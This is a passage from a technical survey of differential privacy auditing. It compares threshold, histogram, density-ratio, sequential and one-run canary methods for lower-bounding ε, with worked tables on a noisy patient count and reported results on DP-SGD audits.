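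*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) proves that the trade-off curves for a single step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent converge to the Gaussian family, even without added noise. The attacker in this theorem tries to recognise a typical record drawn from the data distribution, and the other records in the batch act as the noise. The theorem does not justify assuming a Gaussian curve in an audit, where the canary is chosen to be as conspicuous as possible, often in a dataset chosen to make it easier to detect.

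### Checking the assumption on the scores

An auditor can test the Gaussian assumption by computing μ at several thresholds from the scores already collected. If the scores come from two normal distributions of equal variance, the values of μ differ only by sampling error. Koskela and Mohammadi stress that the threshold cancels only in this case, and they plot μ against the threshold to show a family that does not fit the assumption.

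The table does this for the patient count with Laplace noise of scale 1, whose true ε is 1. It uses exact error rates and converts at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | μ | ε converted from μ | Direct bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.3% | 30.3% | 1.03 | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 18.4% | 50.0% | 0.90 | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6.8% | 81.6% | 0.59 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
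| 3 | 2.5% | 93.2% | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.1% | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.00 |

With Gaussian noise, μ would be 1.00 in every row, but here it falls by almost half between thresholds of 0.5 and 2. With 1,000 runs per side, both of these estimates have standard errors below 0.08, so the auditor would notice the drop. Every converted ε in the table is too high, and the overestimate is largest at the middle thresholds, where the sampling error is smallest.

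The pattern of the values can also help to identify the problem. If the scores follow N(0, 1) without the canary and N(1, s²) with it, the formula gives

μ(t) = t − (t − 1)/s,

a straight line in the threshold t. For s = 1.25, the line rises from 0.8 at a threshold of 0 to 1.4 at a threshold of 3. A steady tilt therefore points to unequal variances, which can arise when the canary changes the spread of the scores as well as their average.

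A flat line is weaker evidence than a tilted one. Suppose the program that releases the patient count with Gaussian noise also clamps its answer, so that the remainder never falls below −2 or rises above 3. Every threshold in that range gives the same error rates as before, so μ is still exactly 1. But the strongest evidence for the canary is now a remainder of 3, which has a probability of 2.3% with the canary and 0.13% without it. The true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is therefore 2.8, while the conversion from μ gives 4.4. The clamped mechanism's trade-off curve differs from the Gaussian curve by at most 0.003 in the false negative rate, so a regret below 0.01 would not have revealed the difference either. A good fit in the middle of the curve does not show what happens at events of probability 10⁻⁵. To learn that, the auditor needs to know how the program generates its noise, which may be in doubt when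 the code is suspect.

The auditor doesn't need to convert μ to ε if the developer claims a whole curve. The developer might claim that a mechanism is 0.5-Gaussian differentially private, or that one step of their code adds noise with σ = 2, which implies the same curve. A lower bound on μ above 0.5 refutes either claim without any assumption about the true curve. But if the claim is ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the auditor has to compare it with an ε. In that situation, Modi and colleagues report two figures for each of their own models, the value converted from μ and the lower one from the direct formula.

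## How can an audit estimate the whole curve without assuming its shape?

The direct bound on ε is valid for any mechanism but often weak. Converting through μ gives a stronger bound but assumes that the curve is Gaussian. An auditor who doesn't trust that assumption can try to use more of the information in the same scores, since a threshold audit only counts how many fall on each side of one cut-off and ignores where on each side they lie.

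### Estimating both distributions with histograms

Koskela and Mohammadi estimate the two score distributions and compute the leakage from the estimates:

1. Run the mechanism n times without the canary and n times with it, and score every output.
2. Divide the range from a to b into k bins of equal width, and extend the first and last bins to infinity.
3. Let p_j be the share of the scores with the canary that land in bin j, and q_j the share of the scores without it.
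4. For each ε, compute Σ max{0, p_j − e^ε · q_j} and the same sum with p and q exchanged. The larger sum is the estimate of δ(ε).
5. Convert the pairs (ε, δ(ε)) into a trade-off curve by taking, at each false positive rate α, the largest value of max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)} over all the pairs.

The sums in step 4 are hockey-stick divergences. Step 5 draws the two straight lines for each (ε, δ) pair and keeps the highest line at every point.

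The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the patient count, with exact probabilities, four bins and ε = 1.

| Score | Without the canary | With the canary | Excess over e times the rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 38.3% | 24.2% | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.2% | 38.3% | 0 |
| above 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 12.7% |

The sum is 0.127, which is the true δ for ε = 1. Four bins are enough here because one of the edges, 1.5, is the optimal threshold for ε = 1. In step 5, the pair (ε, δ) = (1, 0.127) gives the line β = 0.873 − 2.718α, which touches the true curve at α = 6.7%.

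The auditor doesn't have to pick a threshold. At each ε, only the bins where scores are more than e^ε times as frequent with the canary as without it contribute to the sum, and these bins form the "member" region for that ε. The region can have separate pieces, so three bins with edges at −0.56 and 0.56 match the two-sided attack on the canary with random sign.

### Fine bins and coarse bins

Merging two bins can only lower the divergence. The excess of the merged bin is

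(p₁ − e^ε · q₁) + (p₂ − e^ε · q₂).

If the two terms have the same sign, merging them doesn't change the sum in step 4. If their signs differ, the negative term cancels part of the positive one, and the sum falls.

A threshold audit has only two bins. For the patient count at δ = 10⁻⁵, two bins split at 0.5 give ε = 0.81, and the four bins above give 1.53. At ε = 2, the four bins give a δ of zero, but the true value is 0.021. Splitting the last bin at 2.5 gives the true value exactly. With exact probabilities, an auditor who keeps halving the bins approaches the true divergence of the scores.

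With sampled scores, very narrow bins do harm, because each contains only a few scores. Koskela and Mohammadi take their bin width from a classical analysis of histograms by Scott (1979). The squared error of the two estimated densities, added together, is roughly

2/(nh) + (h²/12) · R,

where h is the bin width and R is the integral of P′(x)² + Q′(x)², which measures how steep the two densities are. The first term is sampling noise, and the second comes from treating the density as flat within each bin. The sum is smallest at

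h = (12/R)^(1/3) · n^(−1/3).

For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ, this width is about 3.5 · σ · n^(−1/3), and they suggest the same formula as a rule of thumb for other distributions. With 10,000 runs per side, the width for the patient count is 0.16, which gives about 56 bins for scores between −4 and 5.

With this width, the expected error of the estimated divergence shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many for a single measured rate, whose error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The published proof bounds the total absolute error by the root of the total squared error, but this bound holds only up to a factor that depends on the range of the scores. If that range is bounded, the factor is a constant and the error still shrinks as n^(−1/3).

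On simulated Laplace noise, 100,000 samples per side and 100 bins reproduced the exact curve closely, without any information about the noise.

The rate describes the average error over the whole distribution, but an auditor usually cares about δ = 10⁻⁵, where the histogram estimate has two problems. First, sampling noise pushes the raw estimate up, because step 4 counts positive differences and drops negative ones. Suppose a mechanism ignores the canary, and the auditor sorts 10,000 scores per side into 100 equally likely bins. The estimated δ at ε = 0 will be about 0.056 on average, although the true value is zero. Second, a bin that contains scores only from the runs with the canary adds to δ at every ε. For the patient count, about 13 of 10,000 scores with the canary lie above 4, and most likely none of the scores without it do. If narrow bins cover that region, the estimated δ never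 falls much below 0.001, and the histogram gives no finite ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. A wide last bin avoids this but hides how the two distributions differ within the tail.

### What the error bound allows an auditor to claim

To get a valid lower bound, the auditor has to subtract an allowance for sampling error. Koskela and Mohammadi use a known result about the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of bin probabilities. If

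n ≥ max{ k/τ², (2/τ²) · ln(2/γ) },

then the observed histogram is within τ of the true bin probabilities, except with probability γ. If this holds for both histograms, then for every ε

true divergence ≥ estimated divergence − (1 + e^ε) · τ.

The factor e^ε appears because the divergence multiplies the second histogram, including its errors, by e^ε. Binning cannot increase the true divergence, so a lower bound for the binned scores is also a lower bound for the mechanism.

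One pair of histograms covers all values of ε, so the auditor can search for the most damaging ε without the selection problem that affects thresholds. The bins must not depend on the scores. Koskela and Mohammadi suggest setting the bin width from the standard deviation of the same scores, which slightly violates this condition. Setting the width from a few separate runs would fix this.

With 10,000 runs per side, ten bins and γ = 1%, τ is about 0.033. The table shows the results for the patient count, assuming the best possible bin edges and observed shares equal to their expected values.

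| ε | True δ | Allowance (1 + e^ε) · τ | Lower bound on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.065 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.27 | none |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.69 | none |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the histogram method with its error bound lets the auditor claim an ε of about 1.0. A well-placed threshold, fixed at 2, gives about 1.7 from the same number of runs at the same confidence. The histogram contains more information, but its result is weaker on this mechanism because τ is one allowance for the whole histogram, equally large for common and rare scores, while the Clopper–Pearson limits used with the threshold get tighter when the counts are small.

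Using the 56 bins from the width rule raises τ to 0.075, which leaves no positive lower bound on δ at ε = 1. Using fewer bins doesn't help much, because below about ten bins the second condition on n becomes the limiting one. To get any positive lower bound at ε = 3, the auditor would need about two billion runs per side. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ happens on average 0.1 times in 10,000 runs, however the scores are binned.

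Koskela and Mohammadi acknowledge that the last step of their procedure, from the bounds on δ to an upper bound on the trade-off curve, is also not rigorous. Each (ε, δ) pair contributes straight lines, and a true curve that bends lies above its tangent lines except where they touch it. With finitely many values of ε, the highest line can therefore lie below the true curve between two points of contact, which overstates the leak. They believe the effect is small and ignore it in their experiments. I think they are right that it is small, since the auditor can make the grid of ε values as fine as they like without more runs. The allowance for sampling error is a far bigger problem.

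Histograms can also be combined across training steps. In each bin, the logarithm of p_j/q_j is the privacy loss of an output that lands there. The losses of independent steps add up, so the auditor can compute the distribution of the total loss over many steps from the histogram of one step, and then calculate δ for each ε. Koskela and Mohammadi call this method heuristic and give no confidence intervals for it. In their audit of software libraries, Cebere and colleagues obtain the same kind of distribution with a classifier. They train it to tell the two sets of outputs apart, use its pairs of error rates to estimate the trade-off curve, and convert the curve into a privacy profile and then into a loss distribution, rounding pessimistically in the last step. The rounding accounts for discretisation error, but not for evidence the classifier fails to detect.

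### Approximating the likelihood-ratio test

The histogram method derives the trade-off curve from the privacy profile. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* estimates the curve directly by approximating the likelihood-ratio test, which is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The estimator applies kernel density estimation to each set of scores, replacing every observed score with a narrow bump and adding up the bumps. It then uses the ratio of the two estimated densities in place of the true likelihood ratio.

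The optimal test is hard to estimate when the true ratio is constant over a whole region. Under Laplace noise of scale 1, the ratio is exactly e for every output above 1, so the optimal test at some false positive rates tosses a coin for those outputs. The estimated ratio varies around e and almost never equals it, so the auditor can't tell when to toss the coin. The estimator therefore randomises the threshold. It guesses "member" when the estimated ratio exceeds η + hU, where U is a random number between −½ and ½ and h is small (0.1 in the experiments). If the ratio is nearly constant over a region, the threshold is sometimes above it and sometimes below it, which has the same effect as tossing a coin.

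Integrating the two estimated densities over the "member" region gives both error rates for one η, and repeating this for 1,000 values of η between 0 and 15 traces the curve. The paper proves that the largest vertical distance between the estimated and true curves tends to zero as the number of samples grows. The proof requires continuous densities, density estimates that converge everywhere, an h that shrinks more slowly than the error of those estimates, and a likelihood ratio with only finitely many flat stretches. The theorem gives no rate, so an auditor can't use it to determine how far the estimated curve is from the true one after 10,000 runs.

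The estimator did well in simulations on Gaussian noise, Laplace noise, subsampling and a small version of DP-SGD, with sample sizes from 100 to a million. Each simulation compared 1,000 estimated curves with the known one. The band containing all 1,000 curves was already fairly narrow at 1,000 samples, and at 100,000 it was almost too thin to plot. Computing one curve from 100,000 samples took between 26 and 61 seconds on a laptop. However, the DP-SGD example is much easier than a real training run, because it fits a single number to ten records in ten steps.

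The grid of η also stops at 15, which corresponds to ε = 2.7. In their Gaussian example, which has the same two output distributions as the patient count, a likelihood ratio of 15 occurs at a score of about 3.2 and corresponds to δ = 0.0036. The part of the curve that determines ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ lies beyond the grid, so an estimated curve that looks exact on a plot from 0 to 1 can still be useless there.

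### Testing a claimed curve

The same paper turns the estimator into an auditor that tests a claimed curve. The estimator uses 10,000 samples to find the threshold where the estimated curve lies furthest below the claimed one. The auditor then measures the two error rates at that threshold on fresh samples. Its attack is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an output by a majority vote among the most similar outputs in its training set.

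A classifier trained on equal numbers of outputs produced with and without the canary approximates a threshold of 1 on the likelihood ratio. To move the threshold to 3, the auditor picks a random two thirds of the outputs produced with the canary and replaces each one with a blank symbol. The remaining outputs produced with the canary then outnumber those produced without it only where the original ratio was above 3.

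The auditor draws a square around the two measured error rates and reports a violation if the whole square lies below the claimed curve. The half-width of the square is

√(ln(4/γ)/(2n)) + 12 · √(2c² · ln(4/γ)/n),

where c depends on the dimension of the output and is at most about 3.9 for a single number. The first term covers the error in counting, and the second covers the distance between the nearest-neighbour classifier and the optimal one. At γ = 5%, the half-width is about 0.14 for a million samples, 0.044 for ten million and 0.014 for a hundred million. The second term makes up about 99% of it, and the bound on c grows exponentially with the dimension.

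This explains the number of samples the auditor needed:

| Mechanism | Claimed curve | True curve | Samples at which the auditor found the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | 10 million |
| Small DP-SGD | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 million |

When the claims were true, the auditor raised no alarm in the cases shown. In the limit of many samples, the probability of a false alarm is guaranteed to be at most γ. The guarantee of eventually finding a violation also requires a strictly convex trade-off curve. This excludes Laplace noise and randomised response, whose curves have straight pieces.

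Ten million samples is a lot for auditing a Gaussian mechanism with half the noise it should have. Most of them go toward locating a point on the optimal curve, which an auditor doesn't need to do just to refute a claim. The error rates of any attack lie on or above the optimal curve, so it's enough to show that the error rates of one attack lie below the claimed curve. With a score threshold of 0.75, fixed in advance, about 300 runs per side would typically refute a claim of μ = 0.5 for this mechanism.

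*Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, which shares four authors with the earlier paper, takes this shorter way. It also lets the auditor start without fixing the number of runs. The right number depends on how badly the mechanism violates its claim, which the auditor doesn't know, and cautious auditors have used samples a hundred or more times larger than necessary. Testing again after every new output isn't valid without a correction. In a simulation, a 5% test repeated this way reached a false alarm rate of about 24% after 200 observations. The sequential auditor instead compares the running error rates with a boundary that random fluctuations cross with probability γ, however long the audit lasts. This probability is approximate. The approximation improves with the size of an initial sample, and the paper treats 50 outputs as sufficient.

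The number of runs needed is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The experiments stop every audit at 10,000 outputs. The paper also improves the choice of threshold. Because both error rates are uncertain, it looks for the point farthest below the claimed curve, measured diagonally rather than just vertically. On additive noise with small ε, the auditor found faulty mechanisms with about 10% to 25% of the samples that a sequential auditor of (ε, δ) claims had needed. The two auditors test different kinds of claim, and the paper cautions against treating this result as a general ranking.

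### A limit on every method without assumptions

A program could print a random 128-bit number, drawn from all possible values if the canary is absent and only from a secret half of them if it is present. The secret half was chosen at random when the program was written. Anyone who knows it can detect every canary with a false positive rate of 50%. An auditor who doesn't know it sees random-looking numbers without repeats in both cases, even after a million runs. Histograms don't help, because about half the numbers in every bin are from the secret half.

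Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, prove that no method can handle such cases. They consider tests that should accept any mechanism whose curve lies above one benchmark and reject any whose curve falls below a second, lower benchmark. If the two distributions can be anything, then for every test and every sample size the worst-case probabilities of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance add up to at least one, which is the total for a test that ignores the data.

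The impossibility applies only to lower limits on the trade-off curve. Shi and colleagues fix a family of "member" regions, such as all single cut-offs or all unions of k bins, and estimate the error rates of every region in the family at once. With an allowance for sampling error, these estimates give an upper limit on the curve that holds for any pair of distributions, because every region is a real attack. A lower limit, which would show that no attack does better, holds only if the optimal regions belong to the family. They also prove that the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of outputs that its regions can split in every possible way, must be finite.

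Their upper limit is the rigorous version of what Koskela and Mohammadi draw. It still has to pay for rare events. The allowance at an observed rate t is √(st) + s, with

s = 4 · (d · ln(2n) + ln(32/γ))/n,

where d is the dimension of the family. For unions of ten bins d is 10, and with 10,000 runs per side at 95% confidence s is 0.042. The limit therefore contains no information about events much rarer than 4%. For single cut-offs d is 2 and s is about 0.011. The allowance shrinks towards the tails, unlike that of the DKW band, but with 10,000 runs the constants are so large that the DKW band is still about as good at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a million runs the new limit is clearly tighter there.

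### Fixing one unknown parameter with the total variation distance

As a compromise, an audit can measure the privacy profile only at ε = 0, where it is easy to estimate, and rely on an assumption for the rest. The value there is the total variation distance between the two score distributions, which equals the largest advantage, TPR − FPR, of any attack on the score. If the trade-off curve belongs to a family with one unknown parameter, and privacy always increases or always decreases with that parameter, then this value determines the parameter and therefore the whole curve.

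For Gaussian noise the relation is

total variation distance = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1,

so a distance of 0.383 means μ = 1. Koskela and Mohammadi (2024), in *Black Box Differential Privacy Auditing Using Total Variation Distance*, the first version of their work, built the audit on this distance alone. They compare the scores of some training examples with those of examples held out of the training, and say that the conversion to ε needs "some meta information" about the training algorithm.

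In principle, the value of δ at any ε could give an estimate of the noise. Koskela and Mohammadi prove that for σ > 1 the estimate is least sensitive to errors when ε is between 0 and 1/(2σ). For the Gaussian privacy profile, a small change in μ changes δ(ε) at the rate φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), where φ is the density of the standard normal. The estimate of μ is least sensitive to errors in δ(ε) where this rate is largest, at ε = μ²/2. For the patient count, the rate is 0.40 at ε = 0.5 and 0.35 at ε = 0, so using the total variation distance, δ(0), loses little accuracy. At ε = 4.38, the true ε for δ = 10⁻⁵, the rate is about 0.0002. An error of 0.01 in the distance changes the estimate of μ by about 0.03, while an error of the same size in δ(4.38) would make the estimate meaningless.

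With the 10,000 runs and ten bins from the earlier table, the distance is at least 0.318. This gives μ ≥ 0.82, which converts to ε ≥ 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The histogram alone supported an ε of about 1.0, so the increase comes from the assumption.

As with the conversion from a single threshold, the Gaussian assumption suits DP-SGD but gives a false lower bound for randomised response. For DP-SGD, Koskela and Mohammadi call it a good heuristic, and Dorseuil and colleagues call it a good approximation.

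The auditor can test the assumption by estimating μ from the divergence at several values of ε instead of comparing thresholds. For Laplace noise of scale 1, the estimates are μ = 1.03 at ε = 0, 0.96 at ε = 0.5 and 0.70 at ε = 0.9.

### Assumptions, guarantees and costs

The table sets the methods side by side. All of them assume independent scores and a canary chosen beforehand.

| Method | Further assumptions | What the auditor can claim | Runs per side |
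|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram without allowance | smooth densities, for the n^(−1/3) rate | an estimate of the curve | 100,000 in the Laplace example |
| Histogram with allowance | bins fixed in advance | a lower bound on δ at every ε | 10,000 for ε up to about 1, billions for ε = 3 |
| Density-ratio estimator | continuous densities, few flat stretches in the ratio | an estimate of the curve | 1,000 to 100,000 |
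| Nearest-neighbour auditor | the same, and a strictly convex curve for finding violations | that a claimed curve is false | 10 to 100 million |
| Sequential auditor | a classifier that settles down as data arrive | that a claimed curve is false | up to 10,000 |
| Upper limit over a family of regions | none | an upper limit on the whole curve | depends on the family |
| Total variation distance | a curve with one unknown parameter | a bound on the parameter, hence on ε at any δ | 10,000 for a useful bound |

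For the patient count, none of the new methods beats a good threshold. With 10,000 runs per side and a threshold fixed at 0.5, the conversion through μ gives ε ≥ 4.1, compared with 3.5 from the total variation distance. Additional bins only increase the allowance for error here, because the best attack at ε = 0 is a single cut-off and two bins already capture the entire total variation distance. They are worth using when the canary moves scores in both directions, or when the likelihood ratio rises and falls.

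Methods that need thousands of runs suit mechanisms that run in a fraction of a second, or white-box audits where every training step supplies a score. For their black-box experiments with 10,000 scores per side, Koskela and Mohammadi trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 images. Training a large model 10,000 times is infeasible, whichever method processes the scores.

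## How do thresholds work when the model is trained only once?

An auditor who can afford only one training run can put many canaries into it and get one score per canary instead of one per model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do this with a valid confidence level. Their audit has five steps:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. The canaries whose coins land heads join the training data, and the others stay out.
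2. Train the model once.
3. Score all m canaries.
4. Rank the scores. Guess "member" for the k₊ highest and "non-member" for the k₋ lowest, and make no guess about the canaries in between.
5. Count how many of the r = k₊ + k₋ guesses are correct, and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

In a black-box audit, a canary's score is how much training lowered its loss. In a white-box audit, the score is the sum, over all steps, of each update's component along the canary's clipped gradient.

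The one-run attack has two thresholds, which the auditor sets by rank rather than by value. On average, half of the canaries are in the training data, so the odds that a "member" guess is right are TPR/FPR at the upper threshold, and the odds that a "non-member" guess is right are TNR/FNR at the lower one. For δ = 0, the logarithms of these ratios are the true-positive and true-negative bounds on ε, so a one-run audit measures both bounds at once. Abstaining on canaries between the thresholds has the same purpose as a high threshold in a multi-run audit.

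### From dependent guesses to a valid bound

All the scores come from the same trained model, so they are not independent. If the randomness in training shifts all the scores up or down together, a fixed threshold would produce false positives for nearly all of the absent canaries in some runs and almost none in others. The Clopper–Pearson limit assumes independent errors, so its stated confidence would be far too high. Some earlier auditors scored many canaries per run anyway, without proving that their confidence levels held.

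Steinke and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the output as fixed and the coins as unknown. Once the model exists, all the scores and guesses are settled. Consider one canary's coin, and suppose that someone reveals the coins of all the canaries before it. They don't change this coin's even odds, so if δ = 0, the usual accuracy limit applies, and a guess about this coin is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the earlier coins were. Repeating the argument for each coin gives

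Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ B(v),

where B(v) is the probability that a binomial variable with r trials and success probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) is at least v. The scores can depend on each other in any way, because the argument holds for every possible output. Only the coins have to be independent.

The auditor reports the largest ε for which B(v) is at most 5%. If 750 of 1,000 guesses are right, the odds are 3 to 1, which gives an estimate of ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Allowing for sampling error lowers the reported bound to 0.98.

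A positive δ complicates the bound, because a mechanism may then occasionally reveal a coin outright. The probability of at least v correct guesses is at most

B(v) + 2mδ · max over i of (B(v − i) − B(v))/i.

The factor 2mδ limits the average number of coins that the mechanism can reveal. The maximum covers the worst way to distribute the revealed coins across runs, such as revealing i coins at once in a small share of runs. Because the bound covers this worst case, it holds for any choice of canaries and score.

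### Tight for randomised response, loose for Gaussian noise

For δ = 0, the inequality becomes an equality when randomised response is applied separately to each coin. In an idealised audit by Steinke and colleagues, 98.2% of guesses were right, the highest rate that ε = 4 allows. With 10,000 guesses, the lower bound on ε was 3.87.

They then simulated the same mechanism as the noisy patient count, Gaussian noise with μ = 1, with 100,000 canaries. The best result came from guessing on only 1,510 of them and getting 1,439 right. This gave a lower bound on ε of 2.675 at δ = 10⁻⁵, where the true ε is 4.38.

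Most of this gap, the drop from 4.38 to 3.0, comes from the thresholds. The odds of a correct guess were 1,439 to 71, which gives ε = 3.0 before any correction. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about 2.8, and the δ term lowers it to 2.675. On the scale of the patient count, the upper threshold was about 3.2, but the true ε at this δ requires a threshold of 4.88. Only about five of the 100,000 canaries would have scores that extreme in either direction, which is too few for a useful bound.

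The theorem compares the number of correct guesses with what the worst mechanism with the claimed ε and δ would allow. For ε = 4.38, that mechanism would let an attacker guess correctly about 98.8% of the time on every canary. With Gaussian noise, the best possible accuracy is 95.3% on the easiest 1.5% of canaries and 69.1% on all of them, so even an optimal attack seems to show a smaller ε. Auditing with a single threshold and a single (ε, δ) pair has the same problem.

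The δ term also grows with the number of canaries. Steinke and colleagues construct a mechanism that behaves like randomised response in 95% of runs and uses its entire δ allowance in the other 5%. In those runs, δ is effectively multiplied by m/(0.05 · r), which is about 1,300 in the Gaussian example. They don't expect real training algorithms to behave this way, but see no obvious general way to rule it out.

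Their audit of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 inserted 5,000 gradient canaries, each nonzero in a different single coordinate. The white-box lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. These bounds are similar to those Nasr and colleagues obtained in 2023 with the direct formula, and well below those they obtained by assuming a Gaussian curve.

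### Testing a whole curve at once

An auditor could apply the theorem to every (ε, δ) pair on a claimed curve and reject the curve if any pair fails. But this has the same problem as searching over thresholds without a correction. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, instead test the curve f as a whole. Let p_i be the probability of exactly i correct guesses when the attack makes r guesses. They prove that for every set A of possible counts,

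Σ (i/m) · p_i ≤ 1 − f( Σ ((r − i + 1)/m) · p_{i−1} ),

where both sums run over the counts i in A.

To see why, we can pick one of the m canaries at random. The left side is the probability that the attack guesses this canary correctly and that the total number of correct guesses is in A. If the canary's coin had landed the other way, the same output would have made this guess wrong and lowered the total by one. The sum on the right is the probability of that second case. The two cases differ in a single record, so f limits how much more likely the first can be than the second.

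Suppose the attack made v correct guesses. To test a claimed curve, the auditor assumes that the probability of v or more correct guesses is above 5%. The inequality then gives a minimum probability for v − 1 correct guesses, from that a minimum for v − 2, and so on down to zero. If these probabilities add up to more than 1, the assumption was wrong. The probability of v or more correct guesses under the claimed curve is then at most 5%, so the auditor can reject the curve at 95% confidence. Like the earlier theorem, the test is valid for any dependence between the guesses.

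To report an ε, the auditor needs a family of curves ordered from less to more private. Mahloujifar and colleagues report the most private curve that the test doesn't reject and convert it to ε. For plain Gaussian noise, the family has one curve per noise level. For DP-SGD, they take the sampling rate and number of steps as given and vary only the noise. The reported ε is therefore a valid lower bound only if the true curve belongs to the family, as with the conversion through μ.

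They simulated Gaussian noise at four levels, with between 100 and 10 million canaries. The bound of Steinke and colleagues eventually got worse as the number of canaries grew, whereas theirs kept improving but stayed below the true ε. The best results still came from guessing on a small share of the canaries.

They also generalise the coin flip to a choice among k candidate records, where the attack has to identify which one was in the training data. A correct guess among 50 candidates is stronger evidence than a correct guess between two, so this kind of audit can use fewer canaries.

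### Using the ranks of the guesses

Xiang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how earlier bounds treat abstention. If an auditor has 10¹⁰⁰ canaries and guesses only on the one with the most extreme score, that guess should almost certainly be right. But in their view, the earlier bounds treat it like a guess about a randomly chosen canary.

Their method starts from a claimed curve f and a pair of distributions P and Q whose trade-off curve is exactly f. They imagine that the mechanism releases an independent draw for each canary, from Q if the canary is in and from P if it is out. For a draw y, the best guess is wrong with probability

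1/(1 + e^|L(y)|), where L(y) = ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The auditor releases the r of its m guesses with the largest |L(y)|. The cut is the strongest discarded guess, and W is the share of all possible draws that would rank below it. W follows a Beta(m − r, r + 1) distribution. Given W, the released guesses are independent and each is wrong with probability γ̄(W), the average error rate above the cut, so the number of errors is binomial with r trials. Averaging over W gives the probability of getting no more errors than observed if the claimed curve were true.

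The table applies this to the Gaussian simulation with 100,000 canaries and μ = 1. It assumes that the auditor tests Gaussian curves and that the number of correct guesses equals its expected value.

| Guesses | Correct guesses | Bound of Steinke and colleagues | Bound of Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 1,439 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 69,146 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

The same guesses support a much higher ε when the auditor compares them with the right curve. Abstaining also no longer helps, because every threshold on a Gaussian curve gives the same μ and more guesses reduce the sampling error. Xiang and colleagues ran a simulation with μ = 0.8, and their bound rose steadily with the number of guesses. They still advise against releasing near-random guesses, which are common in real audits.

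They report tight results for several simulated mechanisms once the number of canaries is large. For Laplace noise, the older bound of Steinke and colleagues was also tight. Both audits guessed on the most extreme fifth of the scores, where the likelihood ratio under Laplace noise is always at its maximum. For randomised response with ε = 3.2 and δ = 0.01, the older bound gave nothing useful beyond 100 canaries because of its 2mδ factor, while the new bound was tight.

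These results assume that learning which other guesses were right never makes a guess more accurate than the best single test under f allows. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a program that violates this assumption by publishing all the coins with probability δ and nothing otherwise. They consider such programs too contrived to matter in practice. But the assumption also excludes the mechanism that uses its δ allowance in 5% of runs, which is the kind of case that the factor 2mδ covers. An auditor of suspect code can't easily check whether the assumption holds.

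I think their proof also has a gap when the auditor abstains. It replaces the released guesses one by one with guesses from an independent test and treats each replacement as an improvement. For the patient count, the independent test is wrong 30.9% of the time, but the released guesses, which are the most confident ones, are wrong less than 5% of the time. The conclusion still holds if the mechanism treats each canary independently, as the simulated mechanisms do.

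Xiang and colleagues audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 gradient canaries and 500 guesses. Their lower bounds, averaged over five runs, were 0.46, 2.19, 2.34 and 4.56 for theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The older bound gave 0.16, 0.34, 0.69 and 1.10 on the same guesses. The average of 2.19 is above the theoretical value of 2, which a valid lower bound should rarely exceed. The bound's assumption may have failed, the training code may have leaked more than its privacy accountant calculated, or the figure may be a mistake. They don't comment on the discrepancy.

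### Choosing the number of guesses

Choosing the number of guesses in a one-run audit raises the same selection problem as choosing the threshold in a multi-run audit. Steinke et al. and Mahloujifar et al. both computed the bound for several numbers of guesses and reported the largest. Steinke et al. acknowledge that this lowers the confidence level. They also prove a variant of their theorem in which the number of guesses may depend on the scores. Auditors must choose that number without looking at the coins, so they still can't pick the one that gives the highest bound.

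Dorseuil and colleagues repeated both white-box audits on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and corrected the selection. Most methods for multi-run audits also work here, with the number of guesses in place of the threshold. For example, a holdout splits the canaries instead of the runs. The DKW band doesn't work here because it requires independent scores. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions at 95% confidence.

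| Theoretical ε | Steinke and colleagues, uncorrected | With a holdout | Mahloujifar and colleagues, uncorrected | With a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.65 | 2.69 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

K-fold selection did slightly better than the holdout at small ε. With the best valid method in each case, the bound of Steinke and colleagues fell by 34% at ε = 1 and 13% at ε = 8, and the bound of Mahloujifar and colleagues fell by 33% and 15%. As in the multi-run audits, part of this drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative. At ε = 8, testing the whole curve with a correction still gives a higher bound than testing a single pair without one.

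### When canaries interfere with each other

A better bound can't help if the scores barely separate the canaries that were in the training data from those that were not. This usually happens in black-box audits, partly because the canaries affect each other's scores. If two canaries are similar, a model trained on one also does better on the other, so the loss on the second is weaker evidence of whether it was in the data.

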